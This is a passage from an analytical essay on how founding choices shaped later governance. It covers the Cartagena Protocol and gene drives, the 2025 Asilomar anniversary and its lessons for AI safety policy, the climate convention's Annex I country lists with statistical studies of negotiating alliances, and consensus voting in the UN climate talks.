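4. Within 270 days of the notice, the authority approves the import, with or without conditions, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Days spent waiting for information from the exporter do not count.
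5. If the authority misses a deadline, the exporter cannot treat its silence as consent.

The importing country may refuse the import even when scientists are uncertain how much harm the organism could do, and it may change its decision when new evidence appears. The European Union and most developing countries fought for this precautionary provision against the Miami Group.

The protocol regulates bulk commodities much more lightly. When a country approves a modified crop that others may import for food, animal feed or processing, it must tell the other members within 15 days through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. An importing country can then restrict the crop under its own laws. A developing country without such laws can declare that it will decide after a risk assessment, normally within 270 days. The protocol does not require the exporter to seek consent before the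 first shipment, and it initially let shippers state only that a cargo "may contain" living modified organisms.

This division is based on a cargo's intended use rather than its biology, since a maize kernel can grow whether the buyer meant to plant it or make tortillas from it. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that Mexico, an importing country where farmers still grow many traditional varieties, has since used its own law to ban the cultivation of modified maize and protect native species.

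Medicines received a still broader exception. The protocol does not cover the movement of living modified organisms that are pharmaceuticals for humans if another international agreement or organisation deals with them, though importing countries may still assess the risks of these products. Negotiators wanted to avoid delaying vaccines and duplicating the work of health bodies. They did not settle how much another organisation must do before the exception applies.

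Article 26 lets countries "take into account" socio-economic effects when deciding on imports, but only effects that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, and only in ways consistent with their other international obligations. A country could therefore consider the loss of a traditional maize variety that matters to an indigenous community. It would have more trouble using Article 26 against a crop that harmed no wild or traditional species but put small farmers out of business. The developing countries had got socio-economic effects into the treaty, but the provision still depends on the 1995 description of the problem as one of biodiversity. An expert group later wrote guidance on assessing these effects, but in 2018 the protocol's members only took note of it.

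### Liability and synthetic biology

Liability for damage was the easiest omission to reopen because negotiators in 2000 had left instructions to return to it. The protocol's members were to try to finish liability rules within four years of their first meeting in 2004. They took six years, adopting the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol in October 2010. It came into force in March 2018.

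Many developing countries had wanted an international system under which victims could claim compensation. The supplementary protocol relies mainly on national authorities instead. If a living modified organism that has crossed a border causes measurable and significant damage to biodiversity, the authorities must require the operator responsible to contain the damage and restore what was lost. If the operator does not, they can do the work themselves and recover the cost. States have to address civil claims for damage in their own law, but are largely free to decide how. The members had reopened the subject but stayed close to the original focus on biodiversity.

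Synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms, is a harder test of the old description. In 2014 the convention's 194 members urged governments to regulate it, according to an article circulated by Third World Network (2014), a campaign group based in Malaysia. Two years later they discussed a definition of the field, given in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology". This wording made it easier to treat the new organisms as living modified organisms under existing rules. It also let governments avoid deciding whether they needed a new treaty.

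The hardest case is engineered gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use them against mosquitoes that carry malaria, for example. Laboratory research can be contained, but a released drive is meant to spread. Advance informed agreement also fits poorly, because no exporter is involved when a mosquito flies across a border. The Cartagena Protocol requires states to warn their neighbours about unintentional movements that could do significant harm, but the warning gives the neighbours no right to refuse.

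Environmental groups asked for a moratorium on gene drives at the convention's meeting in Mexico in December 2016, and governments rejected it. In Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*, Andrea Crisanti, a malaria researcher at Imperial College London, expressed relief but predicted that opponents would be better organised next time. In 2018 governments set conditions for releases, which Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* lists as case-by-case risk assessment, measures to limit harm and, "where appropriate", the consent or involvement of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. The first two would have been familiar at Asilomar, but the third concerns who has the right to decide, although governments left themselves considerable room to avoid it.

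Since then, the members have mostly set up expert reviews and written voluntary guidance. The text published by the Convention on Biological Diversity shows that they agreed in 2018 on regular "horizon scanning" for new developments. In 2022 they created a process for it. According to Third World Network, the resulting expert group assessed five topics, including gene drives, self-spreading vaccines for wildlife and the use of AI in synthetic biology. In 2024 governments adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. In its *Outcome Statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, welcomed the guidance as a turning point. Its approval suggests that its members did not expect the guidance to hinder the research.

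The 2024 meeting also took up the unequal position of developing countries. CGIAR's *Notable achievements at CBD COP 16* describes a new action plan on training, technology transfer and the sharing of knowledge. The members asked another expert group to identify the benefits of synthetic biology as well as its possible harms, as set out in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026). Both developing countries and companies had reasons to support this wider description, since developing countries had long wanted more attention to who gains from biotechnology, and companies to its benefits.

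Governments still had trouble agreeing on what the plan would commit them to. In the draft of 1 August 2026, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded "adopts", "takes note of" and "voluntary". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) records that delegates at the preparatory meetings in Nairobi left several recommendations heavily bracketed. Third World Network (2026) blamed a lack of time for the failure to resolve major differences on synthetic biology. At the main conference in Yerevan, Armenia, which ended on 31 October 2026, governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and the risk assessment of living modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

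### What came back at Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. The programme of the anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", can usefully be compared with the original. Its subjects, as listed in Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, included pathogen research and biological weapons, AI, the use of biotechnology "beyond conventional containment" and the framing of the bioeconomy. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* adds synthetic cells and shows that uses beyond containment included those in human bodies.

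The new programme therefore gave some space to all three subjects that the first organisers had set aside. The old safety question also returned in a more alarming form. Michigan Public (2025) reported on the discussion of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise such organisms and that few natural predators could eat them.

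The outcome was much looser than the 1975 statement. Participants wrote proposals called "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 named supporters, a tenth of the 300 participants, before publication. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 of them. Participants could raise many subjects without first agreeing on which mattered most, but a funding agency had no single text to turn into rules.

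The organisers tried to widen attendance by inviting 50 "Next Generation Leaders". One of them, Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, still called the event exclusive in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”* (2025) and summed up its attitude as "move fast, don't ask questions". The participant from ISAAA AfriCenter was much more enthusiastic but noted that few Africans were there. Campaigners and academics disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves, in a statement covered by GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Kennedy had made much the same complaint fifty years earlier.

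### Did Asilomar narrow the debate?

The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, thought the first conference, at Asilomar, had narrowed a discussion that scientists had held more openly since the Second World War. He wrote that it focused "on the means, not the ends". GMWatch has a reason to stress this because it campaigns against genetically modified crops, but Weiner's description of the agenda is accurate. It is harder to establish how much the agenda affected later policy.

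American research rules provide the best evidence that Asilomar's description of the problem shaped later regulation. The NIH took from Asilomar both the principle of matching containment to risk and the system of containment levels, and officials later relaxed the rules by reassessing the same hazards. The Cambridge board also worked largely within this description, although its members were not biologists. The case is fairly strong on the first of the three tests for a lasting choice, because critics had proposed a broader discussion in time for the conference. Researchers also learned from grant conditions and local safety committees to treat biosafety as containment, which provides an observable mechanism for the effect over a generation.

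In the United States, however, government bodies soon took up the subjects that Asilomar had excluded. After religious leaders raised the ethics of genetic engineering with President Jimmy Carter in 1980, a presidential commission published a report on altering human genes in 1982. The NIH committee itself later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy. If Asilomar closed the ethical debate, other bodies reopened it about five years later without much difficulty.

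National law explains later regulation better than Asilomar does. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate biotechnology products mainly under existing laws for food, drugs, pesticides and plants. The European Community wrote special laws in 1990 for organisms modified with particular techniques. Both had inherited the same scientific discussion of hazards, so Asilomar cannot account for the difference. It may help explain why officials on both sides still focused mostly on risks to health and the environment.

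Commerce also influenced the treaty. The exporters in the Miami Group sold grain, which is enough to explain the light procedure for commodities. Several of them, including the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, have stayed outside the protocol. According to Truthdig, 25 countries have not ratified it. Franziska Achterberg of Save Our Seeds, whom Truthdig quotes, blames biotechnology developers for resisting its further development. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving modified crops, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because not all WTO members had joined it.

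The border description of 1995 therefore does badly on the third test, whether a choice outlived its causes, because exporters wanted a narrow treaty then and still do. It is somewhat more useful for explaining the form of later additions. Liability, socio-economic effects and synthetic biology all reached the agenda, but governments tied each to living organisms and biodiversity, or made the result voluntary. Governments' interests explain why the additions were weak, and the mandate helps explain why even supporters of stronger rules had to argue in terms of biodiversity.

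### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have openly borrowed from this history. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks, held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and published 23 principles for AI. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. The method carries over to AI fairly well because a developer can test for a dangerous ability, estimate the risk and decide what protection to require before continuing. The original Asilomar conference also shows that researchers can accept a temporary pause when they expect it to end in workable rules.

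The comparison is weaker on enforcement. In 1975 one public agency funded most of the American laboratories concerned, and it could withdraw their grants. Companies pay for most advanced AI development, so a government that wanted similar power would need legislation of the kind Congress failed to pass in 1977. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetic engineering, describes the private sector as now omnipresent in biotechnology too, including in fields where it was rare at the time of the first conference. One person interviewed by Michigan Public thought cheap and widespread tools for altering genes made another meeting like Asilomar hard to imagine.

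Containment is also harder to apply to AI. A laboratory could study recombinant bacteria for years without letting them out, whereas AI companies earn money by giving people access to their models. Once a developer publishes a model's full parameters, anyone can copy them, and the copies won't die outside the laboratory as Curtiss's weakened strain would. The Asilomar participants could also begin with strict rules and relax them later, because a few years of experiments showed that most of the work was safer than they had feared. AI developers can't be sure that further research will lower their estimates of the risk. The Bletchley hosts' focus on severe risks from frontier models may resemble the choice of 1975. But the matters they set aside, such as jobs and bias, differ from those that Baltimore called peripheral, because millions of people were already using AI when the Bletchley delegates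 met, whereas most uses of recombinant DNA were still in the future at the time of Asilomar.

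## How the climate convention's country lists divided later negotiations

The negotiators of the 1992 climate convention sorted countries into two groups. Those listed in Annex I were to cut their emissions first. The groups hardly changed over the next two decades, although many of the economies in them changed enormously. In 2007 income per head was more than eleven times as high in Qatar as in Ukraine, yet Ukraine was in Annex I and Qatar was not. The statistical evidence on this early choice is unusually good, because researchers have counted which governments supported each other in the talks.

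### Drawing up the list

Rich and poor countries were at odds before the convention sorted them into lists. *Thirty years on* (Weinger, 2023), a history that draws on recordings of the negotiations, describes the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in late 1990, where many delegates from industrial states talked about unsettled science while delegates from developing states talked about power, poverty and development. The developing countries were also divided. Small island states feared rising seas and oil producers feared for their exports, but both negotiated within the Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations.

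Ministers at the Geneva conference declared that developed countries must take the lead. The principle behind Annex I was therefore in place before the formal talks opened in February 1991, but negotiators still had to decide which countries counted as developed.

The climate convention listed countries by name instead of defining the categories. Annex I named the 24 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mostly rich market economies, along with the European Economic Community and eleven former communist countries. The usual count of forty Annex I countries includes a few small or newly independent European states that governments added in 1997. Annex II, which listed those required to provide money, named only the OECD members and the Community.

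Using OECD membership to draw up the lists probably avoided a long argument about thresholds, but it produced some odd results. Turkey was on both lists because it had belonged to the OECD since 1961. Saudi Arabia was on neither, although its income per head in 1992 was about twice Turkey's. The lawyer Daniel Bodansky pointed out at the time that Turkey would have had to help pay for Saudi Arabia's climate measures. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023) gives Israel, Singapore, Kuwait and Qatar as further examples of fairly rich countries outside Annex I.

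The convention also had no rule for moving a country between groups as it grew richer or emitted more. Governments were to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could not move a country without its approval. Amending the lists required consensus or, failing that, a three-quarters majority, and an amendment bound only the countries that accepted it. China or Saudi Arabia could therefore stay off Annex I for as long as it liked.

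### The Berlin Mandate and the Kyoto Protocol

At first the list mattered little, because the convention's goal of returning to 1990 emission levels by 2000 was not a firm legal target. The list became more important in 1995, when the convention's members met in Berlin and agreed that the existing commitments were inadequate. Their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on numerical limits for Annex I countries and ruled out new commitments for everyone else. Some industrialised countries had wanted the talks to cover the richer developing countries too.

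In the resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Annex I countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. Each had its own target, from an 8 percent cut for the European Community to a 10 percent increase for Iceland.

The Berlin Mandate may have done more to divide countries than Annex I did. The 1992 treaty placed mild obligations on the countries listed in Annex I and even milder ones on the rest. In 1995 governments decided that binding limits would apply only to the listed countries, so the others had much more to lose by joining the list. Governments could have drawn up a new list in Berlin, but the treaty already contained one, and most members benefited from being left off it.

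The exemption for developing countries soon met political opposition in the United States. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate unanimously opposed any treaty that set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The United States later signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

Two countries outside Annex I, Argentina and Kazakhstan, offered to take on voluntary emissions targets. Argentina announced its offer in 1998, the year it hosted the climate conference. Castro and Kammerer (2021) explain in *The institutionalization of a cleavage* that neither treaty provided for voluntary targets by unlisted countries, so Argentina would have had to join Annex I. Joining could have reduced the development aid it received and would have put pressure on its neighbours to follow.

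According to Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, other developing countries fiercely opposed both offers because they feared a precedent that would lead to commitments for all of them. The following year, Argentina's government worked out a target linked to the size of its economy, but had no treaty to put it in. Kazakhstan eventually partly got round this problem by declaring itself bound by the Annex I commitments. When it ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, it counted as an Annex I country under the protocol but not under the convention.

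### The constructed peer group hypothesis

Castro and colleagues propose the constructed peer group hypothesis to explain why a government in Asia or Africa might mind if Argentina limits its own emissions. Countries with similar economies tend to take similar positions anyway. The hypothesis is that when a treaty places countries in a formal group, the grouping makes them support one another more than their similarities alone would.

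This could happen in several ways. Delegates in a group meet more often, get to know one another and may come to see the problem in the same way. They may also settle on a common position before they meet the other side. Castro and colleagues compare this to American party primaries, in which each party's members choose a candidate close to their own views, so the two candidates end up far apart. Finally, members who disagree about nearly everything else may share an interest in keeping a privilege the group has, such as an exemption from emission cuts.

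The working paper of 11 January 2012, an earlier version of a 2014 journal article, tests the hypothesis using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily summaries of climate talks. It covers about 90 days of negotiation between the Bali conference of December 2007 and the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. It counts each time one country supported another's statement, associated itself with it or spoke on the other's behalf. For example, in June 2008 Japan supported an EU proposal for a pilot phase on carbon capture and storage, which counts as one instance of Japanese support for the EU.

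The study measured how often 173 countries and coalitions supported each of nine frequent speakers. The EU, the United States and Russia belonged to Annex I. The other six were China, India, Saudi Arabia, the Pacific island state of Tuvalu, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Each score is the number of times a country or coalition supported a speaker, divided by the number of times that speaker intervened. The EU intervened 540 times, so a country that supported it 27 times would score 5 percent. Most scores were much lower, because countries usually did not react to one another. The average score for each speaker ranged from 0.42 percent for the United States to 0.95 percent for China.

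Average income per head in 2007 was about $34,000 in Annex I countries and $8,000 in the others. Countries with such different incomes would probably disagree without any list, so a simple comparison of the two groups would show little about the list's effect. But the groups' incomes overlapped considerably. Ukraine, a listed country, was poorer at about $6,800 than many unlisted ones, while Qatar, which was unlisted, was richer at about $79,000 than nearly all the listed ones. This overlap allowed Castro and colleagues to estimate how much difference the list made among otherwise similar countries.

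They first used regressions, which estimate the effect of Annex I membership while holding other characteristics constant. They considered income, emissions, population, education, language, political freedom, vulnerability to climate change, coal and oil exports, and several other variables. Many of these were too closely related to use together, so a statistical procedure selected which ones to keep in each regression.

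Their second method was matching. They calculated how likely each country was to be in Annex I, given its characteristics, and compared each listed country with the five unlisted countries whose likelihood was closest. The table gives the results of both methods, as the difference in percentage points between listed and comparable unlisted countries. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

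| Speaker supported | Regression | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| EU | +0.65* | +1.61 |
| United States | +0.36 | +1.27 |
| Russia | +3.97* | +5.39* |
| AOSIS | −0.22* | −0.90 |
| African Group | −0.32* | −1.17 |
| Tuvalu | −0.21* | −0.98* |
| China | −0.54* | −1.43 |
| India | −0.50* | −2.89* |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.18 | −1.79 |

As the hypothesis predicts, listed countries gave more support to the three Annex I speakers and less to the other six. In the regressions, Annex I membership was significant for all nine speakers except the United States and Saudi Arabia. Castro and colleagues suggest that Saudi Arabia blocked progress so often that few countries on either side supported it.

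Matching gives larger but much less certain estimates. Only about 39 countries and coalitions had a good enough counterpart in the other group, and only about seven of these were in Annex I. Three of the nine estimates for listed countries are significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the looser 10 percent level. How often a country spoke strongly affected support in the regressions, but Castro and colleagues had to leave it out of the matching because they could not find convincing matches when they included it.

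The very large result for Russia is somewhat suspect. The study did not count individual EU members, since the EU speaks for them. The few listed countries with incomes close to those of unlisted ones therefore probably included Ukraine and Belarus, neighbours of Russia that had their own reasons to support Russia at the time. The results for India and Tuvalu are harder to explain this way.

### Fifty-eight thousand exchanges

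The 2012 study covered only two years and could not distinguish between the proposed mechanisms. Castro and Kammerer addressed both problems with a much larger dataset of the climate talks from 1995 to 2013. They recorded opposition as well as support, and the subject of each exchange. In November 1999, for instance, the EU suggested that more countries might limit their emissions after the first Kyoto period, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. Castro and Kammerer recorded the subject as emission cuts, and counted the exchange as conflict between the EU and each of the other two countries and as cooperation between China and India.

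The dataset contains 62,097 such exchanges, 58,461 of which were usable in the main analysis. Four people coded the bulletins by hand. When two of them coded the same passages, they agreed almost completely.

Castro and Kammerer analysed the exchanges with a relational events model, which treats the talks as a long sequence and uses earlier exchanges to help predict the next one. An ordinary regression would treat each exchange as independent of the others, even though delegates remember who opposed them. The relational events model accounts for whether two countries have supported each other before, for example, and whether they have friends or opponents in common. One part of the model estimates whether an exchange will be cooperative, and another estimates how often exchanges occur.

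One study found that cooperation was 7 to 27 per cent more likely between two countries in the same group than between a listed and an unlisted country. The size of the difference depended on the group, the subject and whether the model included past exchanges. The difference remained after controls for income, emissions, trade, aid, region and many other factors.

The G77 is a serious complication because its members are nearly the same countries as the unlisted group. Developing countries had negotiated together through the G77 since 1964, long before the climate convention, and would presumably have continued to do so without Annex I. Castro and Kammerer's main model controls for shared membership of other coalitions but not the G77. When they added it, the effect of the list weakened but did not disappear. The overlap makes it hard to tell how much of the original effect was due to the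 list and how much to the G77.

### Protected privileges

Castro and Kammerer found no trend towards more cooperation or less conflict within each group over the years. Such a trend would be expected if delegates had gradually developed a group identity. Instead, both cooperation and conflict peaked when the talks were busiest, such as in 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol came into force, and around the Copenhagen conference of 2009. Outside the formal sessions, there were some signs of group identity. In 2009 the Indian activist Leela Raina wrote an article on why one should not date an "Annex I guy", who would be unwilling to commit and would refuse to pay for dinner. But this feeling apparently did not make countries more loyal to their group over time.

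If countries were instead protecting a privilege, the effect should be strongest when they discussed emission cuts, since exemption from cuts was the main benefit of being outside Annex I. Among the unlisted countries, it was strongest on that subject. In the model that includes past exchanges, the coefficients imply that the odds of cooperation (cooperative exchanges per conflictual one) for two unlisted countries were about 2.4 times those for a mixed pair on other subjects, and about 12 times on emission cuts.

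These ratios make the effect sound larger than it is, because five out of six exchanges were cooperative to begin with. If a mixed pair had a 75 percent chance of cooperating, multiplying its odds by 12 would raise the chance to 97 percent. For two Annex I countries, the corresponding ratios were only about 1.6 and 2.2. The EU and the United States disagreed about whether to have binding targets, so emission cuts were unlikely to unite the listed countries. Castro and Kammerer attribute the cooperation among these countries mainly to shared interests and long experience of working together in bodies such as the OECD.

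This is fairly good evidence that the exemption held the unlisted group together, but it does not fully separate the effect of the list from that of the interests behind it. Poor countries would have wanted to avoid the cost of emission cuts in any treaty. Countries whose interests diverged from the group's provide stronger evidence. Small island states had good reason to want limits on China's fast-growing emissions, and rich oil exporters had little in common with Bangladesh, but the list treated them all alike and so gave them a shared reason to resist changes to it. Since the division lasted without growing stronger, it resembles the vetoes discussed earlier more than it resembles increasing returns.

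### How rigid was the divide?

*Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* argues that governments were treating countries individually long before 2015, and that the usual account of two fixed blocs is too simple. The convention contains many phrases such as "if feasible" and "as appropriate", which let governments argue about what was reasonable in their own case. It gives former communist countries some flexibility in meeting their commitments. It also has special provisions for the least developed countries, and names nine further kinds of developing country with particular needs, from small islands to economies dependent on fossil fuels.

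The best example is Turkey, which objected to being on either list. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing it from both. The EU and Australia wanted Turkey to show first that it would accept some obligations, and the EU argued that all OECD members should make commitments. That argument worried South Korea and Mexico, which had joined the OECD after 1992 and were not in Annex I. Mexico insisted that membership of another organisation had nothing to do with its obligations under the convention.

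The argument lasted until 2001, when governments took Turkey off Annex II but left it on Annex I and recognised its "special circumstances". Turkey ratified the convention in 2004 and was still asking to leave Annex I after the Paris Agreement.

Iceland won a different concession. Its economy was so small that a single new factory could raise national emissions by a large share, so in 1998 it proposed that very small economies should not have to count emissions from certain large industrial projects. Canada, the EU and several island states objected, but governments accepted a limited version in 2001, with a ceiling of 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only Iceland and Monaco gave notice that they intended to use it.

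The concessions to Turkey and Iceland show that governments could adjust the system when they wanted to. But both concessions reduced listed countries' obligations, and neither gave an unlisted country a new one. The exemption that mattered most to the unlisted countries stayed intact, so these cases are compatible with the findings of Castro and her co-authors.

Countries sometimes moved between the groups. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* includes Malta and Cyprus among the countries added to Annex I, although Castro and colleagues wrote in 2012 that no country had ever changed groups. Both had joined the EU in 2004, so they already had to follow its climate rules. This probably made their change of status less threatening to other developing countries than Argentina's would have been.

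Studies of conference speeches give conflicting evidence on whether the divide has faded. In *Institutional Roots of International Alliances*, Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen compared 959 speeches that ministers and other senior representatives of 169 countries gave at the yearly climate conferences from 2010 to 2016. They used a program that converts each country's speeches into a set of numbers, which are similar for speeches that use words in similar contexts. Countries listed in Annex I still talked more about emissions and finance, while unlisted countries talked more about adaptation, damage and vulnerability.

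Speeches by unlisted countries were also less alike than speeches by Annex I countries. This is compatible with Castro and Kammerer's finding of more cooperation among unlisted countries, because countries can oppose the same amendment to protect a shared exemption even if they agree on little else and give quite different speeches.

Almquist, Bagozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic networks of negotiation for international climate change cooperation*, reached a different conclusion after studying 1,513 speeches given between 2010 and 2023. They counted a link between two countries whenever one mentioned the other by name, excluding mentions of the conference host. Members of the G77 and China were no more likely to mention one another than other countries were. The average number of links per country also fell from 2.6 in 2011 to 0.8 in 2023, with a brief rise in 2021 during the pandemic.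 Almquist and colleagues think the old divide between developed and developing countries may be eroding.

Their measure is a weak test of that idea. A speaker with three minutes may name another country to thank it, criticise it or report a joint project, and most speakers name hardly any. Two allies can oppose emission targets together for years without mentioning each other in a ministerial speech. Still, the results suggest that day-to-day diplomatic ties shift more than the formal blocs. For the narrower question of who resisted changes to Annex I, Castro and Kammerer's record of support and opposition is much more relevant.

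### What the Paris Agreement reversed

By the late 2000s the division had become hard to maintain. China had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Canada, Japan and Russia refused to take on new targets under the Kyoto Protocol, partly because the United States was outside it and emissions from China, India and Brazil were rising. China, India and several other developing countries offered voluntary pledges at Copenhagen in 2009. Two years later, in Durban, governments agreed to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all".

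Countries still disagreed about the lists. Wuppertal Institute's *Post Lima Pre Paris* records the argument that the 1992 distinction was outdated because many unlisted countries had become richer than some traditional industrialised ones. A group of "like-minded" developing countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, defended the distinction.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Annex I as the basis for emission targets. Every country has to update its national pledge regularly and make it more ambitious over time. Under the agreement, developed countries "should" continue to take the lead with cuts across their whole economies. The final draft used "shall", which would have made this a legal obligation. The United States refused to accept that, which nearly upset the conference on its last day, and the organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction.

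The Paris Agreement ended the exemption that had united the unlisted countries for twenty years, but its terms help explain why those countries agreed to it. It let each government choose its own target instead of extending Kyoto's negotiated targets to everyone. China and India had to make a pledge, but they did not have to accept an emission limit that other countries had helped to set. The United States and other Annex I countries were also free of such limits, so the agreement ended the inequality largely by giving all countries the freedom that unlisted ones had enjoyed.

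Annex I is therefore mixed evidence that an early choice can outlast its original causes. On average, unlisted countries were still much poorer than listed ones in 2007, so the main reason for the division remained. But that reason had weakened or disappeared for China, Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states, which kept their exemption for years afterwards. The list probably had its largest effect on these countries, because almost any rule based on income or emissions would have ended the exemption for some of them sooner. This matters a great deal for the climate because China is the world's largest emitter.

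The old division survives most clearly in disputes about money. The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide finance and only encourages others to do so, without defining either group. In practice, governments use the Annex II list. At the Baku conference in 2024, they set a goal of at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries in the lead. Western governments had pressed for China and the Gulf states to contribute too, but the final text left contributions by developing countries voluntary. Money is where the unlisted countries still have a clear privilege to defend, so the fact that the dispute persists fits Castro and Kammerer's explanation.

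### Rules for leaving a group

Castro and colleagues suggested two remedies in 2012, depending on why the groups had become so divided. If countries had grown loyal to their own group by discussing issues separately, negotiators could hold more of their talks in the open and encourage groups with members from both sides. The only such group was the Environmental Integrity Group, which included Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Mexico and South Korea. If the cause was the privilege, a treaty should have automatic graduation rules, which move a country to the other group when it reaches a set level of income or emissions. The 2021 results support graduation rules.

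The negotiators of 1992 had a model for this in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Developing countries thus had obligations from the beginning, and any that used too much lost the extra time. They later received money and technical help. According to Weinger, the working group that prepared the climate talks in 1990 had taken from the ozone agreements the idea of a general convention followed by detailed protocols. The climate negotiators adopted this sequence but not the method of classifying countries. Since they knew the Montreal Protocol well, a different choice in 1992 was at least conceivable.

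Castro and Kammerer report that scholars widely agree this treatment of developing countries helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. The comparison with climate makes the treatment look somewhat better than it was, because ozone was an easier problem. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could soon sell substitutes. Fossil fuels powered nearly the whole world economy, so a ten-year delay would have reassured India far less in 1992 than it did for refrigerants. India might not have agreed even to a well-designed threshold.

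One of the climate convention's categories, the least developed countries, has a procedure for leaving it. The United Nations regularly reviews the list against criteria that include income, and has removed several countries, such as Botswana and the Maldives. Some governments have asked to postpone their removal because they would lose aid and trade benefits. Graduation rules do not stop countries from defending a privilege, but a country that wants to keep it has to ask for an exception, whereas under Annex I other countries needed that country's consent to end it.

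Such rules would also be hard to adopt, because governments that expect to cross a threshold soon have a strong reason to oppose it, and those far below it may join them out of solidarity, as they did against Argentina. Agreement should be easier at a founding meeting, when few governments know who will be affected first, although in 1992 the governments of South Korea and Singapore could already see that their economies were growing toward such a threshold.

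## How decision rules and standing agendas preserve early choices

The climate convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure at their first meeting, in Berlin in 1995. At that meeting they launched the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, but they could not agree on how to vote, and they have still not adopted the rules. UNFCCC's *COP 31* lists "Adoption of the rules of procedure" as item 2(b) on the agenda for their November 2026 meeting in Antalya, Turkey.

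### The missing voting rule

The draft rules that delegates took to Berlin were quite ordinary. Under rule 42, members would try to reach consensus, and if every effort failed, they could decide by a two-thirds majority. Negotiators had worked under the same voting provision in 1991 and 1992 but never used it. Most UN bodies can vote in at least some circumstances, as Grist points out, and so can the members of several other environmental treaties.

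Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how this routine matter became a serious dispute. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued that all decisions of substance should require consensus. They saw that a protocol with binding emission limits might follow and wanted to be able to block it. Lobbyists based in the United States, with links to fossil fuel and car companies, advised them and passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations so openly that the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

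Donor countries were an obstacle too, along with the oil exporters. The donors, especially the United States and France, wanted consensus on financial decisions because developing countries could easily outvote them. A double majority of donors and recipients might have satisfied both sides, but the United States and some European countries refused it. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones, a proposal donors were certain to reject. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995) records that other developing countries supported a three-quarters majority as a last resort.

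The convention also required members to adopt their rules by consensus. A country that wanted a veto over later decisions could therefore get one by blocking the voting rule, without having to persuade the conference that consensus was the better system.

UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) prints the two remaining versions of rule 42. One allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the other requires consensus on all matters of substance except finance. At the start of the Berlin conference, members agreed to apply the draft rules, except rule 42, without adopting them. They did the same thirty years later in Belém, Brazil, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 November 2025* (2025).

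Delegates in Berlin did hold something close to a vote. Four cities wanted to host the convention's secretariat, and Estrada proposed an "informal survey" in which each country would put its written preference in a box. Canada, whose candidate was Toronto, objected that this was a majority decision under another name. Bonn beat Geneva after three rounds, and the conference then adopted the result by consensus. Governments can evidently accept a majority's choice when the stakes are modest and the procedure is not called a vote.

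### What counts as consensus

Countries in the UN climate talks have never defined consensus. In UN practice it usually means that no country states an objection, but chairs of the climate talks have applied this unevenly. In Copenhagen in 2009, six countries blocked the adoption of the conference's main agreement. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia's objection and said that one delegation had no right of veto. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president brought down the gavel while Russia was asking to speak.

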